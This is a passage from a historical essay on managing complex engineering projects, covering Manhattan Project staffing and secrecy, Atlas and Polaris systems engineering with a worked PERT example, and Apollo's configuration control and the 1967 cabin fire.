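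| Edwin McMillan | Deputy head of ordnance, for the gun | Magnetic methods of studying implosion |
| Bruno Rossi | Radiation detectors | Studying implosion with radioactive material |
| Darol Froman | Electronics | Electrical methods of studying implosion |
| Charles Critchfield | The gun's projectile and target | A component of the implosion bomb |
| Earl Long | Liquefying gases | Machine shops and engineering services |
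| Kenneth Bainbridge | Explosive assemblies | Engineering and tests, then the first test explosion |

Bacher's division needed a new laboratory building and new firing sites, but its work was well under way by early October. Hawkins and colleagues say that the implosion programme "readily absorbed" the chemists and physicists who became available when work on the plutonium gun ended. Some of them had already changed posts. Bainbridge, who had come from Harvard's cyclotron laboratory, held four posts between June 1943 and March 1945.

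Most of these people were applying an existing skill to a new problem. Rossi, for example, used his knowledge of radiation detection to find out what happened inside an implosion. The scientists could do this because they had broad training in physics or chemistry beneath their specialities, which a narrow AI tool may not have.

The existing staff could not fill all the gaps in expertise. Implosion depends on how materials flow under enormous pressure, a subject in which nuclear physicists had little experience. Hawkins and colleagues say that this made the early theoretical work too formal and mathematical. Most of the physical understanding came from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a British consultant, and from von Neumann. Los Alamos also recruited scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge.

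The worst shortage was of machinists, whose jobs could not be filled by reassigning physicists. Six teams went out to recruit machinists in November 1944, and more recruiting followed in February. Because there was no housing for families, the laboratory paid the new men an extra $100 a month to come alone and live in dormitories, which they disliked. The two main shops reached their peak of 446 men at the end of June 1945, almost a year after the reorganisation and less than three weeks before the first test.

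### The computing group

The usual evidence that people doing narrow tasks work better once they know the purpose comes from Richard Feynman, who went to Los Alamos just after finishing his doctorate and became a group leader. His *Los Alamos From Below* describes two cases. Both are his own recollections, told years later as entertaining stories in which he tends to be the hero.

The laboratory had to calculate in advance what would happen when a bomb exploded, which took far more arithmetic than its staff could do on desk calculators. The physicist Stanley Frankel realised that IBM's punched-card accounting machines could do the work. Operators would punch the numbers onto cards and pass them through an adding machine, a multiplier and so on, in a repeating cycle. While waiting for the machines, the group tested the procedure with a roomful of women using calculators. One woman only multiplied,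 another only added, and another only cubed the numbers on the cards that reached her. Feynman says that this was much faster than having each person do every step, and that the women matched the machines' predicted speed until they got tired.

Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, says the punched-card facility was in place by April 1944. The army had staffed it with young men who had shown an aptitude for engineering, but nobody had told them what the numbers were for. Feynman says they solved three problems in nine months. When he took over, he decided they needed to know what they were doing, and Oppenheimer got permission from security for him to give them a lecture. Afterwards, according to Feynman, they worked at night without supervision, invented better methods, and solved nine problems in three months.

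That is a ninefold increase in the rate, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Later in the same account, a colleague asks for a quick result because the group is producing "nearly two problems a month", which would be about a sixfold increase. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that the first implosion calculation took three months and that Feynman's refinement of the process cut the time to less than three weeks. This supports the claim that the work became much faster, but the laboratory doesn't mention the lecture.

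Feynman's account also contains other explanations for the change. Frankel had become so fascinated by the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone and spent his time making one of them print tables the group already had. Feynman gave the group an attentive manager. The group also started running two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colours, so that no machine stood idle. Because these changes happened at around the same time, it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from telling the men the purpose of their work.

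A later episode is better evidence. Shortly before the first test, the group had to finish one calculation in about a month, which Feynman thought impossible. Normally, when operators found a mistake, they had to go back and repeat the work. They had noticed, though, that a wrong number on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, and spread to their neighbours in the cycle after that. So they left the main deck running and recalculated a small deck of about ten cards around the mistake. The small deck moved faster, and when it caught up with the main one, they replaced the bad cards. They did much of this while Feynman was away for three days after his wife's death, and when he came back and tried to intervene, they told him to get out. People who knew only which card went into which machine could hardly have invented this method, because it depends on knowing how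 the numbers affect each other.

Even so, a history that relies on Feynman will probably give him too much of the credit. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, examines the commonly used sources on wartime computing for bias and says they tend to leave out the women who did calculations by hand. Lewis also describes a practical problem that secrecy caused, separate from any effect on morale. IBM could not send a crew to install its machines, so Feynman, Frankel and a colleague had to assemble them.

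### Safety at Oak Ridge

Feynman's other case potentially put lives at risk. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring uranium-235 despite instructions from Los Alamos, so Segrè insisted on going to see what was happening. The Army objected that its policy was to keep information about the bomb at Los Alamos. At Oak Ridge, Segrè saw workers moving a large container of uranium dissolved in water. When he asked, they said they would handle the purified material the same way.

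The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible with far less material. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed anyone nearby, though there would not have been a nuclear explosion like a bomb's.

Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much material the plant could safely keep together, and sent Feynman to explain the results. Feynman found that the danger was worse than Segrè had thought. Segrè had noticed boxes piled up in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Each room might have been safe by itself, but neutrons can pass through walls. The local colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff rules to follow without explaining the reasons. Feynman replied, as Oppenheimer had told him to,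 that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how it worked. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

Once they knew the physics, the engineers at Oak Ridge formed their own groups to do the calculations and began redesigning the plants. Feynman claimed that the plant would otherwise have blown up, which is impossible to check and may be an exaggeration. But *Searching for a response* (2019), a study of his wartime work on amplifiers, confirms that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent such accidents.

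### Which work tolerated ignorance

Most of the project's workers did not know its purpose, yet the factories still produced the fissile material. So specialists do not always need to know the purpose of their work.

The difference seems to be whether somebody else could say beforehand what a correct result looked like. A construction worker could follow a drawing, and a woman with a calculator could cube a number, because a supervisor who knew the purpose had already turned it into instructions. Mistakes were also fairly easy to find, since someone could measure the wall or repeat the calculation. But these workers could do nothing about an error in the instructions that they couldn't see. At Oak Ridge, the workers moving the uranium solution were following mistaken instructions, and only a person who understood both the plant and the physics could see the mistake.

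This suggests that ignorance was tolerable only as long as someone who understood more was looking for mistakes. Groves's project sometimes organised such checks deliberately. An engineer interviewed for the oral history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project recalls that about three months after he arrived at Oak Ridge, he joined a team of seven that went around the plant improving its processes. But Segrè's visit happened only because he insisted on it.

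Ignorance also caused trouble when two groups had to negotiate. The army officers who ran the town at Los Alamos mostly did not know what the laboratory was doing, and Hawkins and colleagues blame this for some of the friction over housing and construction. The missing delivery schedules did more damage because the people who needed them were designing the bomb.

### Spies and dissenters

Secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents detailed information about the design of the weapon. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, gave them information about implosion that confirmed and added to what Fuchs had told them. Neither man knew the other was spying. Feynman lived in the same dormitory as Fuchs and borrowed Fuchs's car to visit his own dying wife. He later learned that Fuchs had used the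 car to deliver secrets.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two, although it still had to find uranium and build reactors. Stricter compartmentalisation might not have prevented the leak, because Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion and would have needed to know some of the most valuable secrets under any rule. But the laboratory's openness probably let him pass on a wider range of information.

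A few scientists objected to the project itself. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come with the British, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after he learned that Germany was no longer seriously trying to build a bomb. His departure had no visible effect on the work. In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory under James Franck, who had earlier run its chemistry division, wrote the Franck Report, which warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and recommended demonstrating the bomb to other countries in an uninhabited place. The same month, a panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer and Fermi told the government that they could not suggest a demonstration likely to end the war.

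In July Leo Szilard, another Chicago physicist, gathered about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender and had refused them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. None of these protests, all made by people who knew they were building a bomb, changed how the government used it, but they influenced the scientists who campaigned for control of atomic weapons after the war.

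## Atlas and Polaris: where systems engineering became a method

Groves and Oppenheimer improvised much of their management as problems arose. In the 1950s, while building long-range missiles, the American armed forces turned the work of fitting parts together into a formal discipline with its own specialist firms, documents and charts. Some Manhattan Project veterans took part. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *People Create High Velocity Outcomes*, von Neumann chaired the committee that advised the Air Force on missiles, and Kistiakowsky was a member. In February 1954 the committee recommended building intercontinental missiles as fast as the technology would allow. The Air Force's first was the land-based Atlas. The Navy's Polaris was a smaller missile that a submerged submarine could fire.

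### Why the parts had to fit first time

Between the world wars, the Army's air service bought aircraft in stages. A company built a prototype, officers tested it and asked for changes, and the company built a second version for more tests before starting mass production. According to *The Secret of Apollo*, Johnson's history of management in American and European space programmes, this method could not work for missiles. A missile flies only once, so every test uses one up, and engineers need a production line before they can begin testing. A missile also has no pilot to correct a fault. Unstable burning in a rocket engine develops in hundredths of a second, and an explosion can follow within half a second.

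Many faults also involved more than one speciality. A rocket engine shakes the entire missile, breaking joints and electrical connections that other firms designed, so neither an engine expert nor an electrical engineer could solve vibration problems alone. Dropping a spent stage raised a similar difficulty, because the signals that fire the separating charges have to be synchronised with those that control the fuel valves. Some rockets also drew electricity from pumps in the engine, so badly timed signals could cut the power to the device that was sending them. The stages might then collide or fail to separate, even if every part had passed its own tests.

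### A firm that set requirements but built nothing

General Bernard Schriever took command of the Air Force's new missile office on 2 August 1954. He came to believe that "management is the pacing factor" in developing weapons (*USAF's Missile Program*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1964). The committee had recommended an organisation like the Manhattan Project's, but Schriever rejected this because he thought missiles were much more complicated than the atomic bomb.

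Schriever also rejected the Air Force's usual arrangement, in which one prime contractor designs a weapon and hires other firms to make parts. Convair, an aircraft company that had been developing Atlas since 1946, was the obvious candidate for prime contractor. Schriever thought it was keeping the guidance and electronics for itself despite having little experience with either. He made Convair one of several associate contractors and hired a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to do the systems engineering and integration.

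Ramo-Wooldridge analysed the design, assessed the contractors and gave them technical directions. The aircraft companies feared that it would become a powerful competitor with inside knowledge of their work. To reassure them, the Air Force barred it in February 1955 from producing hardware for any intercontinental missile it advised on. The ban also meant that the firm had no parts of its own to favour. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it had no vote in choosing contractors. Johnson thinks that even its advisory role may have been illegal, because only government officials were supposed to control the choice.

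Ramo-Wooldridge, whose whole business was how the parts fitted together, comes closer than Groves did to Drexler's picture of the integrator as one more specialist. But its first important contribution came from studying one part in depth: Atlas's nose cone, which had to protect the warhead as it re-entered the atmosphere. Working with government scientists, the firm found that a blunter shape would cut the cone's weight from about 7,000 to 3,500 pounds. Because a missile needs many pounds of fuel and structure to lift each pound at its tip, the required weight of the whole vehicle fell from 460,000 to 240,000 pounds, and the number of engines from five to three. A company that built only nose cones might not have known how much a lighter cone would shrink the rest of the missile.

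Schriever still needed the authority to act on such findings. In 1955 he showed his superiors that building test facilities for the missiles took 38 separate approvals. That November the Secretary of Defense sent all decisions on ballistic missiles to a single committee, which reviewed one development plan a year.

### Concurrency and its costs

Schriever called his approach concurrency, meaning the overlapping of stages of work that normally follow one another. Factories prepared for production, builders put up test sites and the Air Force planned crew training while engineers were still designing the missile. Johnson says Schriever coined the term but did not invent the practice, which the Manhattan Project had also used.

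Because trouble with one part could hold up all the others, Schriever hired second contractors for some subsystems as insurance, and in 1955 he began work on a two-stage missile, Titan, as a backup for Atlas. The historian Jacob Neufeld, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020), describes the use of a separate firm for each major subsystem as insurance too. That seems only partly right. Dividing the work limits the damage one weak firm can do, but a missile is still useless without a guidance system. Atlas was also an easier test of concurrency than it looks because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, its engines and some other systems had nearly reached their final form under earlier programmes.

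The haste soon caused confusion. Ramo-Wooldridge could issue binding directives, but its staff preferred to visit contractors and persuade them, so designs changed without paperwork. When procurement officers negotiated the final contracts, they found that the firms' work no longer matched the official record and that costs far exceeded the planned funding. A committee concluded in June 1956 that almost everyone had cared more about working fast than about following regulations. Agreeing on new procedures took more than six months.

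Atlas also failed at an alarmingly high rate in the tests of 1956 and 1957, according to Johnson. An industry official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a fifth Atlas in a row exploded only six months before the missile was due to enter service. By 1959 Congress was questioning the military's methods because its new weapons cost far more than predicted and often did not work.

Johnson attributes many failures of missiles and spacecraft to interfaces. Some had simple causes, such as mismatched connectors or voltages, but others were very hard to trace. In 1964 the space probe Ranger 6 reached the Moon after a three-day flight and failed to send back any pictures. Engineers eventually found that during launch, propellant had ignited outside the rocket's first stage, an Atlas, and short-circuited some poorly protected pins on a connector. The connector was meant to link the rocket to ground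 equipment, but its circuits also ran to the spacecraft. Inspecting the probe by itself would probably not have revealed the danger.

The Air Force responded to its missile failures with more testing, closer tracking of parts and configuration control. Under configuration control, no part of an agreed design could change until a board had weighed the effect on every other part. By the early 1960s engineers were also recording the interfaces in formal control documents. Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Bellis said in 1962 that concurrency required "MORE formality, not LESS". Johnson calls the resulting methods systems management, and sees it as a compromise between officers who wanted speed, scientists who wanted novelty, engineers who wanted reliability and managers who wanted predictable costs. Air Force managers later took these methods to NASA. Atlas became more reliable. Over its lifetime,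 which ended in 2004, 477 of its 576 launches succeeded, including launches of the versions used for spacecraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Polaris and the PERT chart

The Navy created its Special Projects Office in late 1955 under Rear Admiral William Raborn. The office first worked with the Army on the Jupiter missile, but Jupiter's liquid fuel was dangerous aboard a submarine. In November 1956 the head of the Navy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, argued for a separate missile with solid fuel, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy*. *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation* (Chao, 2026) reports that about 250 prime contractors and 9,000 subcontractors were working on Polaris by 1961.

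Raborn's office had been tracking progress by milestones, comparing what each contractor had done with what it had planned. Milestones were a poor guide to how a delay in one job would affect the others. In 1957 the office and its contractors devised the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT, to forecast these effects. Planners list the tasks and note which have to finish before others can start. The people doing each task then give an optimistic (O), a most likely (M) and a pessimistic (P) estimate of how long it will take. The expected time is (O + 4M + P)/6.

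As an example with invented numbers, suppose a firm has to build and test a small missile. All times are in weeks.

| Task | Can start after | Optimistic | Most likely | Pessimistic | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design | – | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B. Build the motor | A | 6 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| C. Build the guidance unit | A | 5 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| D. Prepare the test site | – | 6 | 10 | 20 | 11 |
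| E. Assemble and test | B, C and D | 3 | 5 | 13 | 6 |

Three chains of tasks lead to the end of the project. A–B–E takes 4 + 10 + 6 = 20 weeks, A–C–E takes 18 and D–E takes 17. The longest chain, called the critical path, sets the finish date at 20 weeks, because assembly cannot start until the motor is ready. The guidance unit could be two weeks late, or the test site three, without delaying the finish. Managers who want to finish sooner should therefore spend extra money on the motor, but cutting its time from ten weeks to six would save only two weeks, because the guidance unit would become the bottleneck.

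PERT also gives a rough estimate of the risk of delay. It takes a task's standard deviation, a measure of how much its length is likely to vary, to be a sixth of the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates. For the three tasks on the critical path, this is 0.67, 2 and 1.67 weeks. If the tasks vary independently, planners can square these numbers, add them and take the square root to get the standard deviation of the whole path, 2.7 weeks. If the total also follows a bell curve, as is usually assumed, the firm has about a 50% chance of finishing within 20 weeks and an 87% chance of finishing within 23. Both figures are too optimistic, because they ignore the chance that the guidance unit or the test site will be late enough to hold up the project.

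### Whether anyone used it

The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky interviewed people who had supposedly used PERT to manage Polaris. None of the contractors' executives said they had used its data, and many thought the Navy's technical officers had. The technical officers thought the programme evaluators had used it, the evaluators thought the Navy's representatives at the factories had, and the representatives also said that others must have used it.

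*The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky 1972), quoted in Laufer and Russell (2014), concludes that it did not matter whether the parts of the management system "functioned or even existed", provided certain people believed in them for long enough. That belief helped Raborn's office win money and priority, and kept auditors from interfering. Peter Morris, also quoted there, says there is considerable evidence that the Navy deliberately oversold PERT. Press coverage of the technique in 1960 almost matched coverage of the first Polaris launch.

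PERT's defenders cite Polaris's results, but the programme's success does not show that PERT caused it. Chao notes that the programme reported a development time 20–25% shorter than expected and delivered the missile in July 1960, three years early. But the Navy had sharply accelerated the project after Soviet advances in 1957, according to Naval Gazing's *NWAS Polaris Part 1*, a hobbyist's history, so finishing ahead of the original plan partly reflects a decision to hurry.

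A better defence of PERT is that drawing up the chart could have helped even if nobody read the reports. Chao cites a 1958 report from Raborn's office which found that PERT encouraged technical staff to plan ahead. To supply the estimates, they had to work out which tasks depended on which and consider how badly each might go. Sapolsky's interviews don't rule this out, since they were about who used the data. The summary of his book on MIT's website is also milder than the passage about belief, and describes PERT as much as a protective device as an effective management tool. Still, Raborn set up a separate branch to check contractors' actual progress, which suggests he didn't rely on reported figures.

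### Known and unknown designs

PERT can only schedule tasks that somebody has thought of. A chart drawn up at Los Alamos in 1943 would have shown the plutonium gun in detail and very little of the implosion work that replaced it, and a chart for Hanford would have had no task for overcoming xenon. A pessimistic estimate allows for a task taking too long, but not for a missing task. Acquisition Talk's *The myth of PERT* (2019), which draws on congressional hearings from 1962, goes too far in arguing that PERT leaves no room for learning during a project. Managers can redraw a chart, and Raborn's office reviewed its charts every two weeks.

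Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, use a theory of design to explain why Polaris and the Manhattan Project needed different management. In this theory, designers' existing knowledge largely settles how a design will develop in some projects, because one choice determines the next or because they can make each choice separately. In others, each choice opens up alternatives that nobody could have deduced beforehand. Polaris was closer to the first kind, so its managers could concentrate on controlling the design process. The Manhattan Project was closer to the second, and its managers explored several solutions at once.

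Polaris had large unknowns of its own, so this contrast is useful but a little too neat. Solid-fuel motors of the size it needed were not yet reliable. The physicist Edward Teller asked the Navy why it was designing a 1965 weapon with 1958 warhead technology, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *High Velocity Outcomes*, and the Navy's design came to depend on the lighter warheads he expected. But these unknowns were confined to particular parts of the design. Planners could assume a size and weight for a warhead that nobody had built and design the missile around it, whereas at Los Alamos the discovery about plutonium ruined the whole gun design.

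Lenfle had grouped the programmes differently in his earlier work with Loch. In a passage quoted in Lloyd's *Lost Roots of Project Management* (2013), they say that the first ballistic missile projects used trial and error and parallel trials, as the Manhattan Project had. Atlas, with Titan as its backup, fits that description. The programmes therefore probably differ in degree, and one programme can contain both exploration and formally controlled work. Formal control is most useful once people can list the tasks and interfaces, and much less so while they are still looking for an approach that works. Lenfle and Loch think that project managers later kept the control and forgot the exploration, which left their profession carrying out "moderately novel projects with a clear mission".

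## Apollo: how one goal was divided and put back together

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy proposed that the United States land a man on the Moon and bring him safely home before the end of the decade. This was a testable goal with a deadline, but well beyond anything the country had done. The only American who had flown in space had been up for 15 minutes and had not gone into orbit. Robert Gilruth, who would run NASA's spacecraft centre in Houston, had told Kennedy that a landing might be possible but he wasn't sure. He recalled this in NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), the transcript of a 1989 discussion among six Apollo managers. The transcript is valuable on how the managers worked, though they were looking back fondly on a success after twenty years.

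### Choosing a route and dividing the work

Kennedy's goal did not specify how to get to the Moon, and NASA considered three main routes. A single enormous rocket could launch a spacecraft that would land on the Moon whole and fly home. Several smaller rockets could instead launch the parts of a similar spacecraft, which the crew would join together near Earth. The third route, lunar-orbit rendezvous, needed one rocket and two spacecraft. Two astronauts would land in the smaller craft while a third waited in lunar orbit in the larger one, and they would then rejoin him for the journey home.

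The third route saved a great deal of weight, because the heat shield and the fuel for the return to Earth did not have to go down to the surface and back up. But the two astronauts who landed would be stranded if their craft could not meet the one in orbit, and nobody had yet steered one spacecraft to meet another. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia, argued persistently for this route. NASA announced in July 1962 that it had chosen it.

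The decision also divided the design work. A single spacecraft would have had to land on the Moon, take off again and survive re-entry into the Earth's atmosphere, so every requirement would have affected the whole vehicle. With two craft, the designers of the lander could ignore the atmosphere, and the designers of the command module, the cabin that came home, could ignore the lunar landing. Owen Morris, chief engineer of the lunar module, recalled that work on the command module could begin before NASA had settled the route, since the crew would need a cabin for the trip out and back in any case.

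More than 500 contractors worked on Apollo, according to *The Program Management Concept*, a history of how NASA managed it. These firms had the largest shares of the work.

| Part | Job | Main contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V first stage | Lift the vehicle off the ground | Boeing |
| Saturn V second stage | Carry it almost to orbit | North American Aviation |
| Saturn V third stage | Reach Earth orbit, then leave for the Moon | Douglas |
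| Saturn V instruments | Guide the rocket | IBM |
| Command module | House three astronauts and bring them back through the atmosphere | North American Aviation |
| Service module | Supply power, oxygen and the main engine | North American Aviation |
| Lunar module | Land two astronauts and return them to lunar orbit | Grumman |

George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme from 1967, writes in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that one rule behind this division was to keep the interfaces between complicated pieces of equipment as simple as possible. Only about 100 wires ran between the Saturn V and the spacecraft, mostly for a system that detected emergencies. A signal from the rocket could make the spacecraft fire its escape motor, but the spacecraft's own batteries supplied the current. Low writes that one person could understand the whole interface and deal with the effects of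 a change on either side. With ten times as many wires, he guesses, NASA would have needed a hundred or perhaps a thousand times as many people. A hundred is about right if people had to consider how each pair of wires might interact, because 100 wires make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 wires make 499,500.

This supports Drexler's view that an integrator can specialise in how the parts fit together. But the interface was simple only because designers who understood both the rocket and the spacecraft had made it so.

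### Matching offices

George Mueller took charge of NASA's human spaceflight office in September 1963. He had begun his career in missiles and space at Ramo-Wooldridge, the Air Force's systems engineering firm. At NASA he found three strong-willed centres, each with its own way of working. Houston was responsible for the spacecraft, the Marshall centre in Alabama for the rockets, and the Kennedy centre in Florida for the launches.

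Mueller divided the programme office at Washington headquarters into five sections, which covered schedules and money, systems engineering, testing, reliability and quality, and flight operations. He set up the same five at each centre, and most of the contractors copied the arrangement. Morris said that you could ring the matching office anywhere in the programme and reach somebody with the same responsibility as yours, even if you had never met. On his earlier projects he had known almost everyone and managed through personal relations, which was impossible with tens of thousands of people.

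The new offices cut across the centres' existing engineering departments, and Mueller remembered that people greeted his methods with "downright disbelief". He had Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had run the Minuteman missile programme, direct Apollo from Washington. Phillips had central authority over design, purchasing, testing, training and much else.

### Reviews and change requests

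NASA's *ASK Bookshelf*, which summarises Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo*, credits Phillips with introducing project reviews and configuration control throughout Apollo. *Apollo Spacecraft Program Management Systems*, an appendix to the official report on the Apollo 13 accident, describes how these worked. At a preliminary design review, before detailed drawing began, NASA and the contractor agreed on the requirements. At a critical design review, when the contractor had finished 90–95% of the engineering, the two checked it against the requirements and fixed the drawings as a baseline. Inspectors later compared the first finished article with those drawings.

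Each spacecraft then had its own readiness reviews before it left the factory, about five weeks before launch, and two days before launch. The last factory review covered only what had changed since an earlier one, so that nobody had to go through the whole history again.

NASA recorded the interfaces in formal documents, as the missile programmes had. Mueller thought strict control of these interfaces was the most important thing his office did, and said that the parts almost always fitted together when they arrived in Florida.

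Once the baseline existed, any change to it needed permission. If Beech Aircraft, which made the spacecraft's oxygen tanks, had wanted to fit a heavier heater in them, its request would have gone through the following steps.

1. Beech's own board classifies the change. One that affects the specification, performance, cost, quality, safety or interchangeability of the tank is Class I, and Beech has to send it to North American, which is buying the tanks. Beech may approve lesser changes itself, but reports them.
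2. North American's board, under the company's programme manager, decides whether to submit the change to NASA.
3. NASA's office at the North American factory can approve changes to test procedures. This change alters the hardware, so it goes to Houston.
4. A panel in Houston for the command and service modules, under the NASA manager responsible for them, can approve most changes to hardware. But a heavier heater alters the spacecraft's mass, which puts it beyond the panel's authority. So would a cost of more than $300,000, a late delivery, or an effect on an interface with equipment that another panel controls.
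5. The Configuration Control Board, chaired by the manager of the whole spacecraft programme, makes the decision. Its members include the heads of Houston's technical directorates, so an engineer can ask about the power supply and a flight planner about the extra weight.

If the board approves, the change usually applies to every spacecraft that has not yet flown. Staff also have to update the simulators, because astronauts who trained on the old arrangement could make mistakes with the new one.

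Low assumed that every change was undesirable because it cancelled the experience engineers had gained from testing and flying the old design. His board reviewed a small piece of plastic for an astronaut's ballpoint pen in the same technical detail as a new hatch. It met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969 and considered 1,697 changes, approving 1,341 and rejecting 356, or 21%. He considers this rejection rate small and explains that people had already filtered out proposals that were not essential to flight safety. He found few decisions, if any, that he would have made differently, but he was judging his own board, and the figures don't show how many of the rejected changes would have done harm.

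### Testing parts and testing everything

Low regarded testing as the main reason the spacecraft was reliable. Before installing a component, technicians shook it and exposed it to heat and cold, severely enough to reveal a bad solder joint without weakening a good one. They ran 11,447 vibration tests on 166 types of component, and 5% failed. In 3,685 thermal tests on 127 types, 10.3% failed. If those percentages are shares of the tests, the technicians caught roughly 570 failures by shaking and 380 by heating and cooling, in components considered ready to install. More than half of the failures were electrical. Most of these tests were meant to find manufacturing mistakes, but there were so many that they sometimes exposed faults in a design that had barely passed its original test.

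Larger tests included 40 parachute drops and 100 impacts of command modules on land and water. But NASA couldn't reproduce a whole launch on the ground, and its managers disagreed about how to test a new rocket in flight. Wernher von Braun's engineers at Marshall were used to testing in sequence, with each launch supplying data for the next. Mueller wanted all-up testing, which meant flying all the stages live on the first launch.

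A calculation with invented figures shows why he preferred all-up testing. Suppose a rocket has three new stages, each with a 10% chance of a fault that ruins its first flight, and engineers can find and fix a fault after one failure. Adding one live stage at a time takes an average of 3.3 launches, three planned and 0.3 to repeat failures, while all-up testing takes an average of 1.3. Even if all three stages were certain to fail the first time, all-up testing would need four launches and adding the stages one at a time would need six.

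The saving depends heavily on whether engineers can find the fault. Max Faget, who headed engineering in Houston, liked the idea but thought the real danger was a large failure that nobody could explain. An early failure would also destroy the good stages above the bad one.

The first Saturn V, Apollo 4, flew almost perfectly in November 1967. The second, Apollo 6, suffered major failures in April 1968 because of defects in the rocket's propulsion and in the section that joined it to the spacecraft. Low says that these defects had not been apparent on Apollo 4, so one successful flight had not been enough to show that the rocket was reliable. Engineers traced the problems through extensive ground tests and changed the hardware, and the next Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon.

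That flight, Apollo 8 in December 1968, also shows an advantage of dividing the spacecraft. The lunar module was late, so NASA sent the command and service modules to the Moon without it. Navigators used the flight to work out how to calculate lunar orbits accurately, which they had struggled to do.

### The warnings of 1965

In late 1965 Mueller asked Phillips to find out why North American was behind schedule and over budget on both the spacecraft and the Saturn's second stage, and Phillips's team spent two weeks at the company. NASA's *Phillips Report* (1965) describes a firm in which each department set its own tasks, schedule and budget, and the programme managers did not control the interfaces between departments. Its engineers were not following the configuration procedures they had agreed with NASA. Workmanship was poor, and NASA's inspectors were finding many faults that the company's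 own inspectors had missed. Equipment was leaving the factory with thousands of hours of work still to do. Phillips nevertheless thought the division could do the job better with fewer people.

Mueller wrote separately to the company's president, in a letter NASA has published with the report. He listed the flights he had postponed and the test vehicles he had cancelled because of the delays, and said he had "absolutely no confidence" that North American would meet its future commitments.

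### The fire

On 27 January 1967 a cabin fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee as they rehearsed a launch at Cape Kennedy. They were in a command module built by North American Aviation, on top of an unfuelled rocket. NASA appointed the Apollo 204 Review Board, named after the planned mission. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, 1,500 people from government, industry and universities supported the board's investigation.

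The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* identify an electrical arc near the floor as the most probable cause of the fire, though investigators never established the exact source. The cabin contained pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, a little above normal air pressure, and many combustible materials lay near possible sources of sparks. The fire raised the pressure, which kept the astronauts from opening the inner hatch. They quickly lost consciousness and died from breathing toxic gases.

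The board also found that nobody knew how many jobs were outstanding when the module left the factory. North American had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders when it delivered the module. It released another 623 after delivery, and 22 of these were too recent to be in the configuration records. The company's rules on where flammable materials could go differed from NASA's. On the evening before the test, staff received 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure. The board did not think the revisions contributed to the accident, but said they arrived too late for people to become familiar with them.

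Whether Phillips had foreseen any of this became a political question. NASA's witnesses told senators that his findings were unrelated to the fire (Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, *NASA-Spacecraft Contractor Relations*, 1968), and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says that his report had little direct bearing on it. His main findings did concern delays, costs, workmanship and paperwork, and he did not warn of a fire. But the board found bad wiring in the module that burned and incomplete records for it, and Phillips had complained about workmanship and configuration control at the same company thirteen months before the fire. He had identified conditions that made an accident more likely, and NASA had an obvious interest in denying any connection.

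NASA redesigned much of the command module. Its most important change was to restrict the amount and position of combustible material, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *NASA Response to Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations of the Apollo 204 Review* (1968). It also added a quick-opening hatch and a fire extinguisher, and from then on classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. NASA froze the design of Block II, the improved version of the spacecraft, and decided that astronauts would fly only in that version. They would still breathe pure oxygen in space, at about a third of the pressure, because a mixture of gases brought a risk of the bends if the cabin lost pressure. NASA eventually used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad.

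The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. Grissom's crew had been due to fly in February 1967. The fire delayed the programme as a whole by less than that, because neither the Saturn V nor the lunar module had flown yet, and NASA tested both without crews in the meantime. Christopher Kraft, who ran flight operations, believed the pause allowed NASA to meet Kennedy's deadline, because engineers finally had time to apply what they had learned on earlier spacecraft. They also fixed 125 other problems. Kraft's view is plausible, but nobody can check whether NASA would have missed the deadline without the pause.

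### Which method should have caught the hazard

NASA's managers thought they had dealt with the danger of fire by removing every source of ignition. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) found no adequate explanation for their failure to see that the test was hazardous. The committee blamed overconfidence after a long run of successful tests and flights with pure oxygen.

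Interface control should have revealed that NASA and North American had different rules on flammable materials. Resolving the difference would probably have removed some of the flammable material from the cabin. Configuration control should have kept an accurate record of the cabin's contents, but Morris admitted that before the fire people had made many small changes in a hurry and done the paperwork afterwards. Even with a perfect record, somebody would still have had to see that the contents were dangerous together.

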